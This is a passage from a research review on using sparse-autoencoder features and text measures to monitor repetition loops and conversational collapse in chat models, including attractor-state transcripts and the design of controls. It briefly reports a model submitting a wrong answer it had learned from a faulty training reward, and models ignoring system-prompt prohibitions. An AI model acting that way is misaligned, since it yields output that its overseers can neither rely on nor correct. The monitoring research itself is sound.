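In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Base-model SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well, with an error 7 to 9 percentage points higher than in more favorable comparisons. The gap was smaller for the two Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

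But good reconstruction doesn't mean that the same features are active. The researchers ran identical text through each base model and its chat version and selected the tokens whose activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE allows 100 active features per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them on these tokens.

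Refusal shows why this could mislead someone reading the labels. For each of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers selected the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. Only five were on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's features could control refusal in that model, but one built from the base model's features mostly failed to.

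Some of the features that matter for refusal in the chat model therefore respond differently in the base model, so a label based on base-model activations might not mention refusal. Labels for features that matter for repetition could have the same problem. An easy remedy would be to keep the SAE but write new labels from chat-model activations, using a set of conversations that includes loops.

### "Answer thrashing" in Claude Opus 4.6

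A feature's label can also suggest an emotion. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes "answer thrashing" during training, in which the model went back and forth between two answers. In one transcript, the model works out that the area of a triangle is 24 but keeps writing 48. It notices the mistake, writes in capital letters, blames a demon and finally submits 48.

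This is closer to a paraphrase loop than a verbatim one, because the model keeps making the same mistake in different words. An error in the training data seems to have caused it by rewarding the model for answering 48.

Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it, and found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words, also produced explanations such as "the standard answer is 48". Both results support Anthropic's view that the model had memorized the wrong answer. So the feature that best explains this case of thrashing has a label about a number, not about repetition or distress.

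Anthropic also found several features that it calls "suggestive of internal representations of emotion". A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing, and one for self-deprecating admissions of error was active in many of them. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and also when the model was stuck on a difficult integral but not thrashing.

Anthropic measured the activity of these features. Concluding that the model internally represents panic depends on the labels, and concluding that it experiences panic would require much more. Anthropic is cautious about claiming experience and says it is uncertain whether concepts such as wellbeing apply to Claude at all. It is less careful about the labels in the overview of the same chapter, where it refers simply to "internal features for negative emotions".

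Some of the activity may simply be a response to the text. The transcripts contain outbursts such as "AAGGH", and a feature that responds to distressed writing should be active on them no matter who wrote them. It would be more informative to know whether the panic feature became more active before the first outburst, or whether it would stay active if someone rewrote the same working in a calm tone.

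Anthropic also found the panic feature active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. This counts against the explanation above, since the feature seems to respond to more than distressed words. It might respond to difficulty, for example, or to repeated attempts at a problem. But the same finding makes the feature a poor sign of answer thrashing.

Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes "in a non-spurious context", which implies that it excluded some activations as spurious. It gives no rate for episodes of answer thrashing, so readers cannot tell how much more common the activity was there. Its section on these features also describes no steering, so it is unclear whether the features influenced the model's behavior. Anthropic saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside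 training.

### Why labels are still useful

Labels let a researcher search a large dictionary of features for words such as "repeat", "copy" and "loop", then test the features that turn up. One set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B has roughly 2.4 million features across all layers, and labeling all of them would cost about $470 at Paulo and colleagues' price.

Some labels pass such tests, as the Qwen Team found in experiments with its Chinese-language feature. Repetition is a harder case, partly because several kinds of ordinary text resemble it.

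These tests can be automated. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an AI agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises the explanations based on the results. For a feature labeled "repetitive text", SAGE could write many versions of the five test texts above and check which ones activate the feature.

Better labels may not be enough, though. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes another labeling agent and reports signs of a limit to how good its labels could get. The paper suggests that the limit may come from the features themselves, through splitting, absorption and unrelated meanings within a single feature, but it calls its evidence weak. If an SAE has split repetition across ten features, an observer would have to watch all ten even if an agent had labeled each one correctly.

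## Long conversations between chat models

Most of the evidence so far comes from single answers, but conversational collapse develops over many messages. Researchers have studied it almost entirely by reading transcripts or measuring the finished text.

### A catalogue of endings

The broadest collection of transcripts is *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from February 2026. An attractor state is a condition a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The researcher connected two copies of a model, gave each the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and let them talk for 30 turns after one of five vague openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the five openings, although five conversations are a small sample.

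GPT-5.2 tends to design things. In one conversation, two copies of it drafted a "Growth Contract" and kept writing new versions, while each asked the other for personal details that neither had. When the researcher asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies discussed how gyms grade their routes, revised one sentence together, and then sent it back and forth unchanged. They later shortened it to "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale."

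Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in loops less firmly. Two copies agreed they had reached a natural end, then exchanged several empty messages until one remarked that trading silence was itself a loop. A commenter noticed that this model's transcripts read as if the copies knew from the start they were talking to another AI, so its system prompt may have been different.

The researcher also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints (copies saved during training), and found that the kind of collapse changed during training. Early in training on example answers, the model repeated short strings, including a chain of lengthening postscripts ("P.P.P.P.S."). At a later checkpoint, every conversation became an exact cycle of two messages. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought back varied content, such as programming tutorials and a fantasy story. Late in reinforcement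 learning, four of five conversations ended in messages like "(Just being. Together.)". A monitor tuned on one of these checkpoints could therefore easily fail on the next.

Some OLMo conversations ended in repeated goodbyes that never concluded. One message begins "May the harbor of our conversation remain a place of calm", and the reply repeats the same wishes with different images. The post describes this as different words each turn, which is true only of neighboring messages. The reply shares 3 of its 33 three-word sequences with the message before it, while the first speaker's next message shares 14 of its 31 with that speaker's previous one. A detector that compares each message only with the one before it would miss most of this repetition.

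Telling a model not to collapse did not reliably help. The researcher wrote a system prompt that forbade GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks, numbering its versions or making decision trees. By turn 22 of an open-ended conversation, the model had produced a branching decision system anyway. Three conversations about climbing, with the same prohibitions, stayed on topic, though in very technical detail.

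Models can also become repetitive without a second model to talk to. The blog post *Does AI Get Bored?* (2025) describes an experiment that left models almost without input for a simulated ten hours. The only replies were updates on the time remaining. The models often fell into long runs of messages that copied the previous message or meant the same thing.

### Compression ratios of the conversations

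A commenter on the February 2026 post compressed each file of conversations with brotli, a general-purpose compressor. Here, high ratios mean repetition.

| Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (two files) | 10.9 and 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (two files) | 11.1 and 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | 3.8 |

The ranking roughly fits the transcripts, since OLMo and Trinity Large fell into verbatim loops more often than the other models did.

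But the numbers are very crude. Claude Opus 4.6's compression ratio is about four times the 2.62 measured for news articles with a different compressor, even though its conversations are far from verbatim loops. This may be partly because longer text raises the ratio, or because the files store some text more than once. Files for pairs of different models had ratios of only 3 to 4. A gap this large could come from how the researcher saved the files, so it doesn't establish that mixed pairs repeat themselves less.

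Four files labeled with the same OLMo checkpoint had ratios from 17 to 54, so small differences between models mean little. One Llama file had a ratio of 1.2, lower than that of ordinary prose, and was probably almost empty. Each ratio covers a whole file, so it cannot show when a conversation began to collapse.

### Debates that turn into mutual praise

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. The system prompts told one model to believe the statement under discussion and its opponent to believe the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only ten turns because of the cost.

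A separate language model scored each message. The table compares the average scores in the first and last three turns.

| Trait | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message (−1 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Share of rebuttal | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Hedging (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Positive tone | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The share of social or transitional content that adds nothing to the argument is a better sign of collapse than agreement, since a good debate can end in agreement. That share rose from about 2% to 51% for GPT-4o mini and from about 3% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but reached only 11% for Grok 4.1. In a debate between GPT-4o mini and Gemini about school uniforms, the two models ended up praising each other's thoughtfulness and dedication in nearly the same phrases each time.

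Conversations with other models ended differently. Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, repeated slogans word for word, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing one paragraph about responsible citizenship. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to comment on the conversation itself and wrote "I need to gently interrupt this pattern". Its partners started doing the same. For example, after Claude Haiku questioned whether the participants in a debate about phones in schools had tested their consensus, Gemini praised the insight and began analyzing the conversation.

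Ko and Geiping also measured how much wording consecutive messages shared, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order. The score settled at about 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude, so conversations can drift far with little copying.

### A map of texts

The paper's main result is that each model's conversations with itself drift toward a characteristic region of a "latent space", which here is an embedding of the finished text. Ko and Geiping passed each message through SBERT, a separate network that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtracted the average for each topic. This procedure doesn't use the debating models' activations, so it works on Claude and Gemini, whose activations outsiders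 can't record.

The map is good evidence about the models' output. Conversations started in a shared region and then separated, and repeated runs reached similar places. The pattern also held when the researchers removed the opposing roles.

One of the paper's measures of separation is much weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages. The paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the value can never be below 1. If two models both end at the points 0 and 2 on a line, each model's spread around its mean is 1, and the average squared distance between their endpoints is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. The score is 2, although the endpoints are identical. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08.

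A second, sounder test in the paper scores how well the endpoints cluster by model, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compares that score with those from randomly shuffled labels. The score was only 0.066, but shuffling almost never produced one as high. So the regions are real but overlap a good deal, at least in the two-dimensional version of the map used for this test.

"Collapse" also describes some models better than others. By the last turn, Gemini's messages on the 20 topics had become more alike, and their spread had fallen to 60% of its initial level, while the spread of Claude Haiku's messages had grown by about half.

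### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known example of how these conversations end is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, while the vocabulary shrank drastically. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including harmful ones.

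The sample in *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a post about possible explanations for the state, starts with a full paragraph about consciousness meeting itself, continues with "Namaste" and a line about an eternal dance, and ends with "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]". Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Anthropic's welfare researcher Kyle Fish, describes Sanskrit terms, emojis and pages of silence broken only by periods.

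One explanation is that small tendencies build up. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interviewee suggests that models learn during fine-tuning to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted. When two copies have finished with a topic, they express gratitude, and each reply then builds on the last. If every reply were 5% warmer than the one before, warmth would grow about elevenfold over 50 replies. Nobody has measured warmth this way, but a bias too small to notice in one answer could dominate a long conversation. The same process could turn GPT-5.2's interest in design into endless new versions.

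Some models other than Claude also show this pattern. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to themselves for 60 messages, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

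These results are also based on text. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 14 messages at a time and assigned them to one of six phases, from the opening of the conversation to "symbolic compression". The phases come from earlier work on the bliss pattern, so none obviously fits a conversation that collapses into, say, a loop about climbing grades.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then placed each finished conversation before a new harmful request and counted safe answers. The share of safe answers rose in all five models that had room for improvement, though only slightly for GPT-4.1 nano. A model that answered everything with silence would also look safe, but Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse more harmless requests than before. Apparently these two models could still answer a new question normally and had not broken down in general, even though the conversation had lost its purpose.

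### The Assistant Axis

One study, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), does measure activations over long conversations. It identified a direction in activation space that tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. Like an SAE feature, this axis can be measured at any point in a conversation, but it was found by looking for one particular contrast instead of training a large dictionary. According to Ko and Geiping, models drift along the axis in extended conversations, especially when reflecting on themselves or talking to vulnerable users.

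This is the closest evidence that something measurable inside a model changes as a conversation goes wrong. The bliss conversations contain much self-reflection, so they seem likely to produce such a drift. But Ko and Geiping group the work with studies of single models that use simulated users or repeated generations, so it does not directly cover two chat models talking to each other.

The axis also measures persona, not repetition. Two copies of OLMo that endlessly offer each other help may be repeating the most typical assistant phrases, so the axis might show little drift even though the conversation is plainly stuck. Conversely, it could show a lot of drift when a model leaves its assistant persona to write a good short story.

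### Which endings a repetition feature would catch

The repetition features in *Qwen-Scope* were active both in endless loops and in requested copying. If they respond to any match with earlier text, their activity should differ greatly between these endings. The table gives predictions, but nobody has tested them on conversations like these.

| Ending | Expected feature value | Complication |
|---|---|---|
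| The same two messages in alternation | High | A simple text comparison also catches it |
| Farewells built on one template | Moderate, highest on reused phrases | Depends on how exact a match the feature needs |
| New versions of one document | High on the copied parts | Useful editing looks the same |
| Praise in stock phrases | High once the phrases recur | Polite conversations also reuse phrases |
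| Praise or spiritual talk in fresh words | Low | The conversation may already have lost its purpose |
| Rows of periods or one repeated symbol | High | The warning comes very late |
| Empty messages | Unclear | Only the markers between messages are left to measure |

The word-overlap scores suggest that such a feature would work best on the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron debates and worst on the Grok and Claude debates. It would be least useful in a bliss conversation. The early praise and philosophy are varied, so its activation should stay fairly low until the vocabulary shrinks to a few symbols, and by then any reader could see what had happened.

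Features with other labels might react earlier. Neuronpedia lists one for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labeled "transcendence and spirituality", which could become active as a conversation turns to cosmic unity. But if the label is right, the feature should also be active when a user asks for help with an essay on Buddhism. An alarm based on it would detect a topic that often accompanies one kind of collapse, rather than the collapse itself.

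Features for words like "loop" and "pattern" could mislead in a different way, because they might be most active when a model notices the repetition and tries to get out of it. Claude models often remark that a conversation has become a loop. In one conversation from the February 2026 post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a color called "synchroil" and wrote vows to honor it. Claude then warned of "pattern-lock", but the two models still ended up exchanging the same wave emoji.

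Short excerpts are an even bigger problem when the repetition spans several messages. A feature of the base model Llama-3.1-8B is labeled "instances of repetitive phrases and structures", but Neuronpedia displays it on 128-token passages, which would often be too short to contain both a message and its later copy. Those passages can't show whether the feature responds to repetition at that distance.

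### No recordings of SAE features turn by turn

No published study appears to have recorded SAE features turn by turn while a conversation between chat models collapsed, so there is no direct evidence of whether a repetition feature rises before, during or after the collapse. The predictions in the table extrapolate from recordings of single answers.

Several projects have studied closely related questions. *mapping llm attractor states*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, groups conversations by text embedding and predicts which group a conversation will join. It suggests looking at which neurons are active in each group, but only as possible future work.

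McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to push Llama 3.3 70B off topic mid-answer. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. So a model can sometimes recover from a disturbance in its activations, but the researchers created this disturbance themselves and did not study conversations between models.

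Researchers have also used Gemma 3 27B and an SAE to read long logs of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate by message. The player earned a small reward for each message, and some features that were stronger on logs from later in training pointed to duplicate messages. This comes closest to a recording of degenerate communication, but the features come from the model that read the logs, which may not be the model that wrote them. The researchers also summed each feature's values over a whole log, so the totals don't show whether a feature rose before or after the duplicates appeared. They confirmed the duplicates with a pattern search of the text, so a text-only baseline could find them too.

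The missing experiment is feasible. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released SAEs that anyone can download, and Neuronpedia returns feature values for Llama 3.3 70B token by token. Its batch requests accept at most four prompts of 256 tokens each, far too little for a 30-turn conversation, so researchers would probably need to run the model and the SAE themselves. Qwen3-8B would take less compute, and SAEs exist for both its base and instruction-tuned versions.

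Both models had high compression ratios in conversations with themselves, so researchers should be able to collect verbatim loops easily. Those are the easiest endings for a feature to detect, but also the ones for which it is least needed. A more informative study would also include a model that drifts into varied praise, because an internal signal could reveal something there that a count of repeated words would miss.

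## Experimental controls that separate the model's state from the text it reads

Suppose researchers record a repetition feature while two chat models talk, and its activation rises at the tenth message. If the text also changes there, the feature may only be responding to the new words. To rule that out, researchers need comparisons with other texts, other features and other models. The comparisons worth making depend on what information an activation could add to the transcript.

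### Text and weights fix the activation

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation. At each token, the model computes its activation from those weights and the tokens so far, and the SAE computes the feature's value from the activation. Chance comes in only afterwards, when the software draws the next token from the model's predicted probabilities, and that token then becomes part of the text. So for some complicated function g,

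$$f_i(x_t) = g(\text{tokens } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{weights})$$

A feature contains no information beyond what is in the text and the weights. The model has no separate record of being stuck, or even of having written the earlier words itself. If someone copied a looping reply token by token into a new conversation, after the same question and inside the same markers, every feature would have the same value as in the original loop, apart from rounding differences.

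Features may still add information to a text-only baseline, because they depend on the model's weights and the baseline does not. In tests by Duan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B looped on 41% of the LoopBench problems and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on only 15%, although the two models are about the same size. Given the same half-finished answer, they could well have different chances of looping. A count of repeated words would be the same for both models, but a feature might reflect the difference.

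A useful control therefore tests whether a feature predicts what this particular model does next better than a text-only baseline does. The comparison is fair only if the baseline receives all the text that the model receives. If a hidden system prompt contains an instruction to repeat every answer, a feature may seem unusually predictive to an observer who has only the visible messages.

### Quoted loops and requested loops

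A simple control is to paste a loop the model produced into a user's message, perhaps with the question "How many different sentences are in this log?" If the feature activates as strongly on the pasted text as it did in the original loop, it responds to repeated text no matter whose turn it is in. Its activation at the start of the model's reply is more informative. If it is still high at that point and the model answers normally, the feature is a poor predictor of looping.

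The quoted loop should start about as far into the text as the original did. The two conditions may well differ, since Mahaut and Franzon found that base models process natural and pasted loops differently even when the wording is identical.

In the second control, the user asks for the repetition. *Qwen-Scope* includes two examples of benign copying, but in both the model copies each passage only once. A closer match would be to ask the model to write the sentence from a real loop 40 times, then compare the feature's activation on the same word in the same numbered copy of both texts. This controls for the possibility that the feature responds whenever the model writes copies.

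If the values differ, the wording of the request could be the cause, because "repeat this sentence" adds a word about repetition to the context. Researchers can check this by varying the request, for instance by asking for labels for 40 identical boxes.

### Shuffled words and incoherent text

A loop also uses a few words very often. Shuffling its words keeps their frequencies but breaks up the phrases. The jacket loop from the first section, "pack a light jacket and pack a light jacket and", could become "a light jacket and pack light a and jacket pack". The share of repeated single words stays at 0.50, but the share of repeated pairs falls from 0.44 to zero. A feature that stays high on the shuffled version responds to word frequency.

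Shuffling removes repetition less completely from long loops. If a sentence of 12 different words occurs ten times, shuffling all 120 words still leaves roughly a third of adjacent word pairs repeated, because there are so few different words to combine. Only about 3% of three-word sequences would repeat, so the check should use sequences of at least three words.

Shuffled text is also gibberish, so the feature may be responding to anything odd. Researchers can test this with incoherent text that doesn't repeat, such as ordinary prose with shuffled words or output sampled at a very high temperature. A feature that activates strongly on all of these may still be a useful sign of degenerate text in general, but its label shouldn't mention repetition.

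### The same transcript, read by another model

Researchers can also run one model's transcript through a second model. The second model doesn't have the first one's weights, so any information in its activations about what the first model will write next must come from the text. It therefore serves as a strong text-only baseline, and it can detect paraphrase loops that a count of repeated words would miss.

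Features in different models don't correspond one to one, so a fair comparison runs the same search in both models and uses the best feature from each. Suppose model A's best feature predicts A's loops with an AUROC of 0.80. If model B's best feature also reaches 0.80 on A's transcripts, A's feature probably reflects something in the text that any capable model would detect. If B's feature reaches only 0.65, A's feature may reflect how A processes the text, or B may just be worse at processing text. Repeating the comparison on B's transcripts helps to decide. If each model's feature predicts that model's own loops better than the other model's feature does, the difference isn't simply due to one model being better at processing text.

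### Matching tokens and positions

The Qwen Team compared each repeated token with its first occurrence, which controls for the token but not its position. Comparing it with the same token at a similar position in a long ordinary reply would control for both.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing and found one with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had read the feature at the last token, which was more likely to be a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human texts.

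Researchers can make the same mistake with loops. A looping reply usually runs until it hits a token limit, which can cut it off mid-sentence, whereas an ordinary reply tends to end with a full stop. If researchers read a feature for unfinished sentences at the end of each reply, it would seem to detect loops very well.

Steering experiments also need a matched comparison feature for each feature they steer. In the matched pairs that Liu and Deng tested, the coherent feature's top word had a median score change of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Pairing repetition features in a similar way would show whether an equally large change to the activation, made with a comparison feature, also starts or stops loops.

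### Chance finds in a large dictionary

The Qwen Team's plot uses one random feature, which is a weak comparison for a feature that researchers picked as one of the best out of tens of thousands.

Suppose researchers have five looping replies and five ordinary ones. A feature unrelated to loops, but whose values vary freely, has a 1 in 252 chance of being higher in all five loops than in any ordinary reply. In a dictionary of 65,000 such features, about 260 would separate the two groups this way by chance. Real dictionaries would produce fewer, since most features are inactive in most texts, but searching all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would multiply the number.

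The simplest protection against chance findings is to select features on some replies and test them on others. Researchers can also repeatedly shuffle the "looping" and "ordinary" labels at random and rerun the whole search each time, to see how well the best feature predicts meaningless labels.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a large dictionary can do well even when training hardly shapes it. The paper uses three versions of partly random SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One froze the feature directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each feature direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

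Besides scoring the labels, the researchers tested whether a single feature could identify a concept such as a text's sentiment or topic. Accuracy was 0.69 with partly random features and 0.72 with trained ones. They also tried to edit one fact without changing others, for example by changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. On this test, partly random features scored 0.73 and trained ones 0.72.

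These headline comparisons understate the value of training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. On the editing test, the soft-frozen SAEs matched the trained ones, but SAEs with completely fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. On the concept test, though, SAEs with completely fixed directions matched fully trained ones at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Finding one feature that separates looping from ordinary text is much like the concept test, so success at it is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated anything the model uses.

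The same paper tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they found were mostly the common ones. If a model had a direction for being stuck, it would rarely be active, so an SAE could easily miss it.

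### A model that has learned nothing

Another control is to randomise the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and on the models before any training.

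A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the random models' labels scored about as well as the trained models' labels, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a separate control, where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. So labels can fail this test, but a model doesn't need to have learned anything for its labels to pass.

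The likely reason is that a word such as "jacket" has a consistent vector even in an untrained model, so an SAE can find a feature for it and a label can describe that feature perfectly. The random models' features did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found that SAE features scored better than baseline directions in a model's activations. The two results are compatible, because outscoring other directions in a trained model doesn't show that the features depend on training.

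A model with random weights would make a good control for repetition features because it never learned to write, so it cannot be stuck in any meaningful sense. Researchers could feed it the same loops and ordinary replies, train an SAE on its activations and repeat the search. Some features might well respond to frequently repeated words, because even an untrained model mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation. If the best of these features separated loops from ordinary text as well as the trained model's features did, the text alone would be enough to explain the separation. Nobody appears to have tried this with repetition features.

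### Retraining the SAE

A feature may also be an artifact of one SAE training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero, then looked for the same features in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

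They trace this to a few enormous values that many models produce at certain tokens. In the ten models they tested, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layer's activations along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different handful of features, whose other effects cancel out. Setting one of these features to zero disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature can look important for reasons that have little to do with its label.

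The problem was severe in Qwen-2.5-7B, where only 6% of the top features recurred, and absent in two Gemma 2 models, where 87% and 92% did. It mostly disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training. The Qwen Team filtered out activations of extreme size when it trained its SAEs, which may have helped. It also chose its repetition features by how much their activation rose in loops, not by their importance, so the figure of 47 in 50 doesn't carry over to them. The problem is one more reason to check for the feature in a second SAE, especially before an experiment that switches it off.

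### SAE features against simpler probes

Even a real and reproducible feature may work less well than a simpler tool. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including a plain linear probe and a small neural network.

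Their main test imitates someone who picks, for each task, whichever of several methods does best on validation data. The researchers then score that choice on new data. They ran the test with and without SAE probes among the options. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having it available made the average result slightly worse.

Loops are rare, so examples are scarce and the classes are unbalanced. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under both conditions, with as few as two training examples and with as little as 5% of the data in one class, and found no meaningful improvement in either. The probes also generalised poorly. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same sentences. A repetition feature that works on looping sentences could likewise fail on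 looping digits, so a test should include kinds of loop that were not used to select the feature.

A further experiment shows how an unfair baseline can make a feature look better than it is. When every method used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. They won on 19.6% when they could use every token but the baselines still had only the last one, and on 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too. For the same reason, someone who averages a feature over a whole conversation should compare it with a text measure over the whole conversation, not with a count in the last message.

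In one result more favorable to SAEs, a single feature for ungrammatical text beat the plain linear probe on sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabeled, according to a majority of three language models. This could matter for repetition because most loop labels come from crude rules about the text, and a feature that disagrees with such a rule might be right.

All of these baselines use activations, so the study doesn't compare activations with text alone. It does suggest that anyone who only wants to detect loops should try a plain probe first. A feature's main advantage would be that people can inspect it.

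### Many continuations from one prefix

The strongest test of claim (b), that the model is about to repeat, uses many continuations of the same text. Researchers cut a reply off before any repetition meets their rule and keep the earlier part, called the prefix. The prefix and the model's weights fix the feature's value at the end of the prefix. The researchers let the model continue from there 100 times with ordinary random sampling and count how many continuations loop. They repeat this with a few hundred other prefixes.

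The share of 100 continuations that loop is a much better measure of how close the model is to looping than a single continuation. One continuation either loops or doesn't, and chance plays a large part in which.

The last step is to ask whether the feature predicts that share once text measures have had their say. If p is the chance of a loop, T a text measure and F the feature's value, a standard model is

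$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bT + cF$$

Researchers fit the predictive model with and without the feature's term, F, on some of the prefixes and compare the two versions' predictions on the rest. If the version with F predicts better, the feature adds predictive information that the other terms don't provide.

This invented example has three pairs of prefixes, and both prefixes in a pair have the same share of repeated three-word sequences. The last two columns give two possible outcomes of the experiment.

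| Prefix | Repeated sequences | Feature value | Loops in 100, outcome 1 | Loops in 100, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2% | 2.1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| D | 10% | 3.0 | 24 | 16 |
| E | 25% | 1.2 | 30 | 43 |
| F | 25% | 4.4 | 58 | 45 |

In the first outcome, the prefix with the higher feature value loops more often in every pair. The best prediction from the repeated sequences alone is each pair's average (5, 15 and 44 loops), which is typically off by 9 loops. Knowing the feature value could reduce that error.

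In the second outcome, the same predictions are off by less than one loop on average, which leaves almost no error for the feature to explain. The feature still has a correlation of about 0.5 with the number of loops, because it tends to be higher in text that already repeats. That correlation alone would make the feature look like an early warning.

A real test needs better text measures than this one, including the length of the prefix, recent counts of "Wait" and "But", and a second language model's estimate of whether the reply is repeating itself. The entropy of the model's next-token prediction would also be worth including, and it requires access to the model but not an SAE.

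The sampling settings have to stay the same throughout. Temperature strongly affects how often models loop but doesn't change the activation at the end of a prefix, so the same feature value can correspond to different chances of looping at different temperatures.

The amount of computation also limits this test, since 300 prefixes with 100 continuations of 1,000 tokens each require generating 30 million tokens. If only one continuation in 1,000 looped, the 100 continuations for a given prefix would contain no loop about 90% of the time, so the test is practical only with models and prompts that loop fairly often.

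The same design can test claim (c), that the feature helps to produce the repetition. Researchers have the model continue one prefix in three ways: normally, with the feature turned down, and with a matched feature turned down. If the share of continuations that loop falls only in the second condition, that would be good evidence that the feature contributes to the repetition, because all three start from the same text.

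### Thresholds and false alarms

A feature needs a threshold to work as an alarm. A threshold chosen on the test data will look better than it is, so Duan and colleagues chose theirs using 50 ordinary transcripts per model that they kept out of the test.

Even so, it is puzzling that the alarm flagged at least 24% of the ordinary test transcripts for every model. The threshold was above the highest sum in 50 ordinary transcripts, so a new transcript of the same kind should exceed it no more than about 2% of the time (1 in 51).

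The paper's "maximum" may not cover all 50 transcripts, or the test transcripts may have been longer. Length could matter because the alarm subtracts the average score for ordinary reasoning at each sentence. In ordinary text, the sum then does not tend to fall and can drift upward over a long answer. Engineers usually subtract a value between the normal and faulty averages, so the sum tends to fall back to zero in ordinary text. Whatever the cause, a threshold should come from data that resembles the conversations in which people will use the alarm.

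Even with good separate data, most alarms can be false because loops are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of looping replies and also goes off in 5% of normal ones. If 1% of replies loop, then 1,000 of 100,000 replies do, and the alarm catches 950 of them. It also goes off in 4,950 of the 99,000 normal replies, so only 950 of 5,900 alarms, or about 16%, are true. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of replies that loop.

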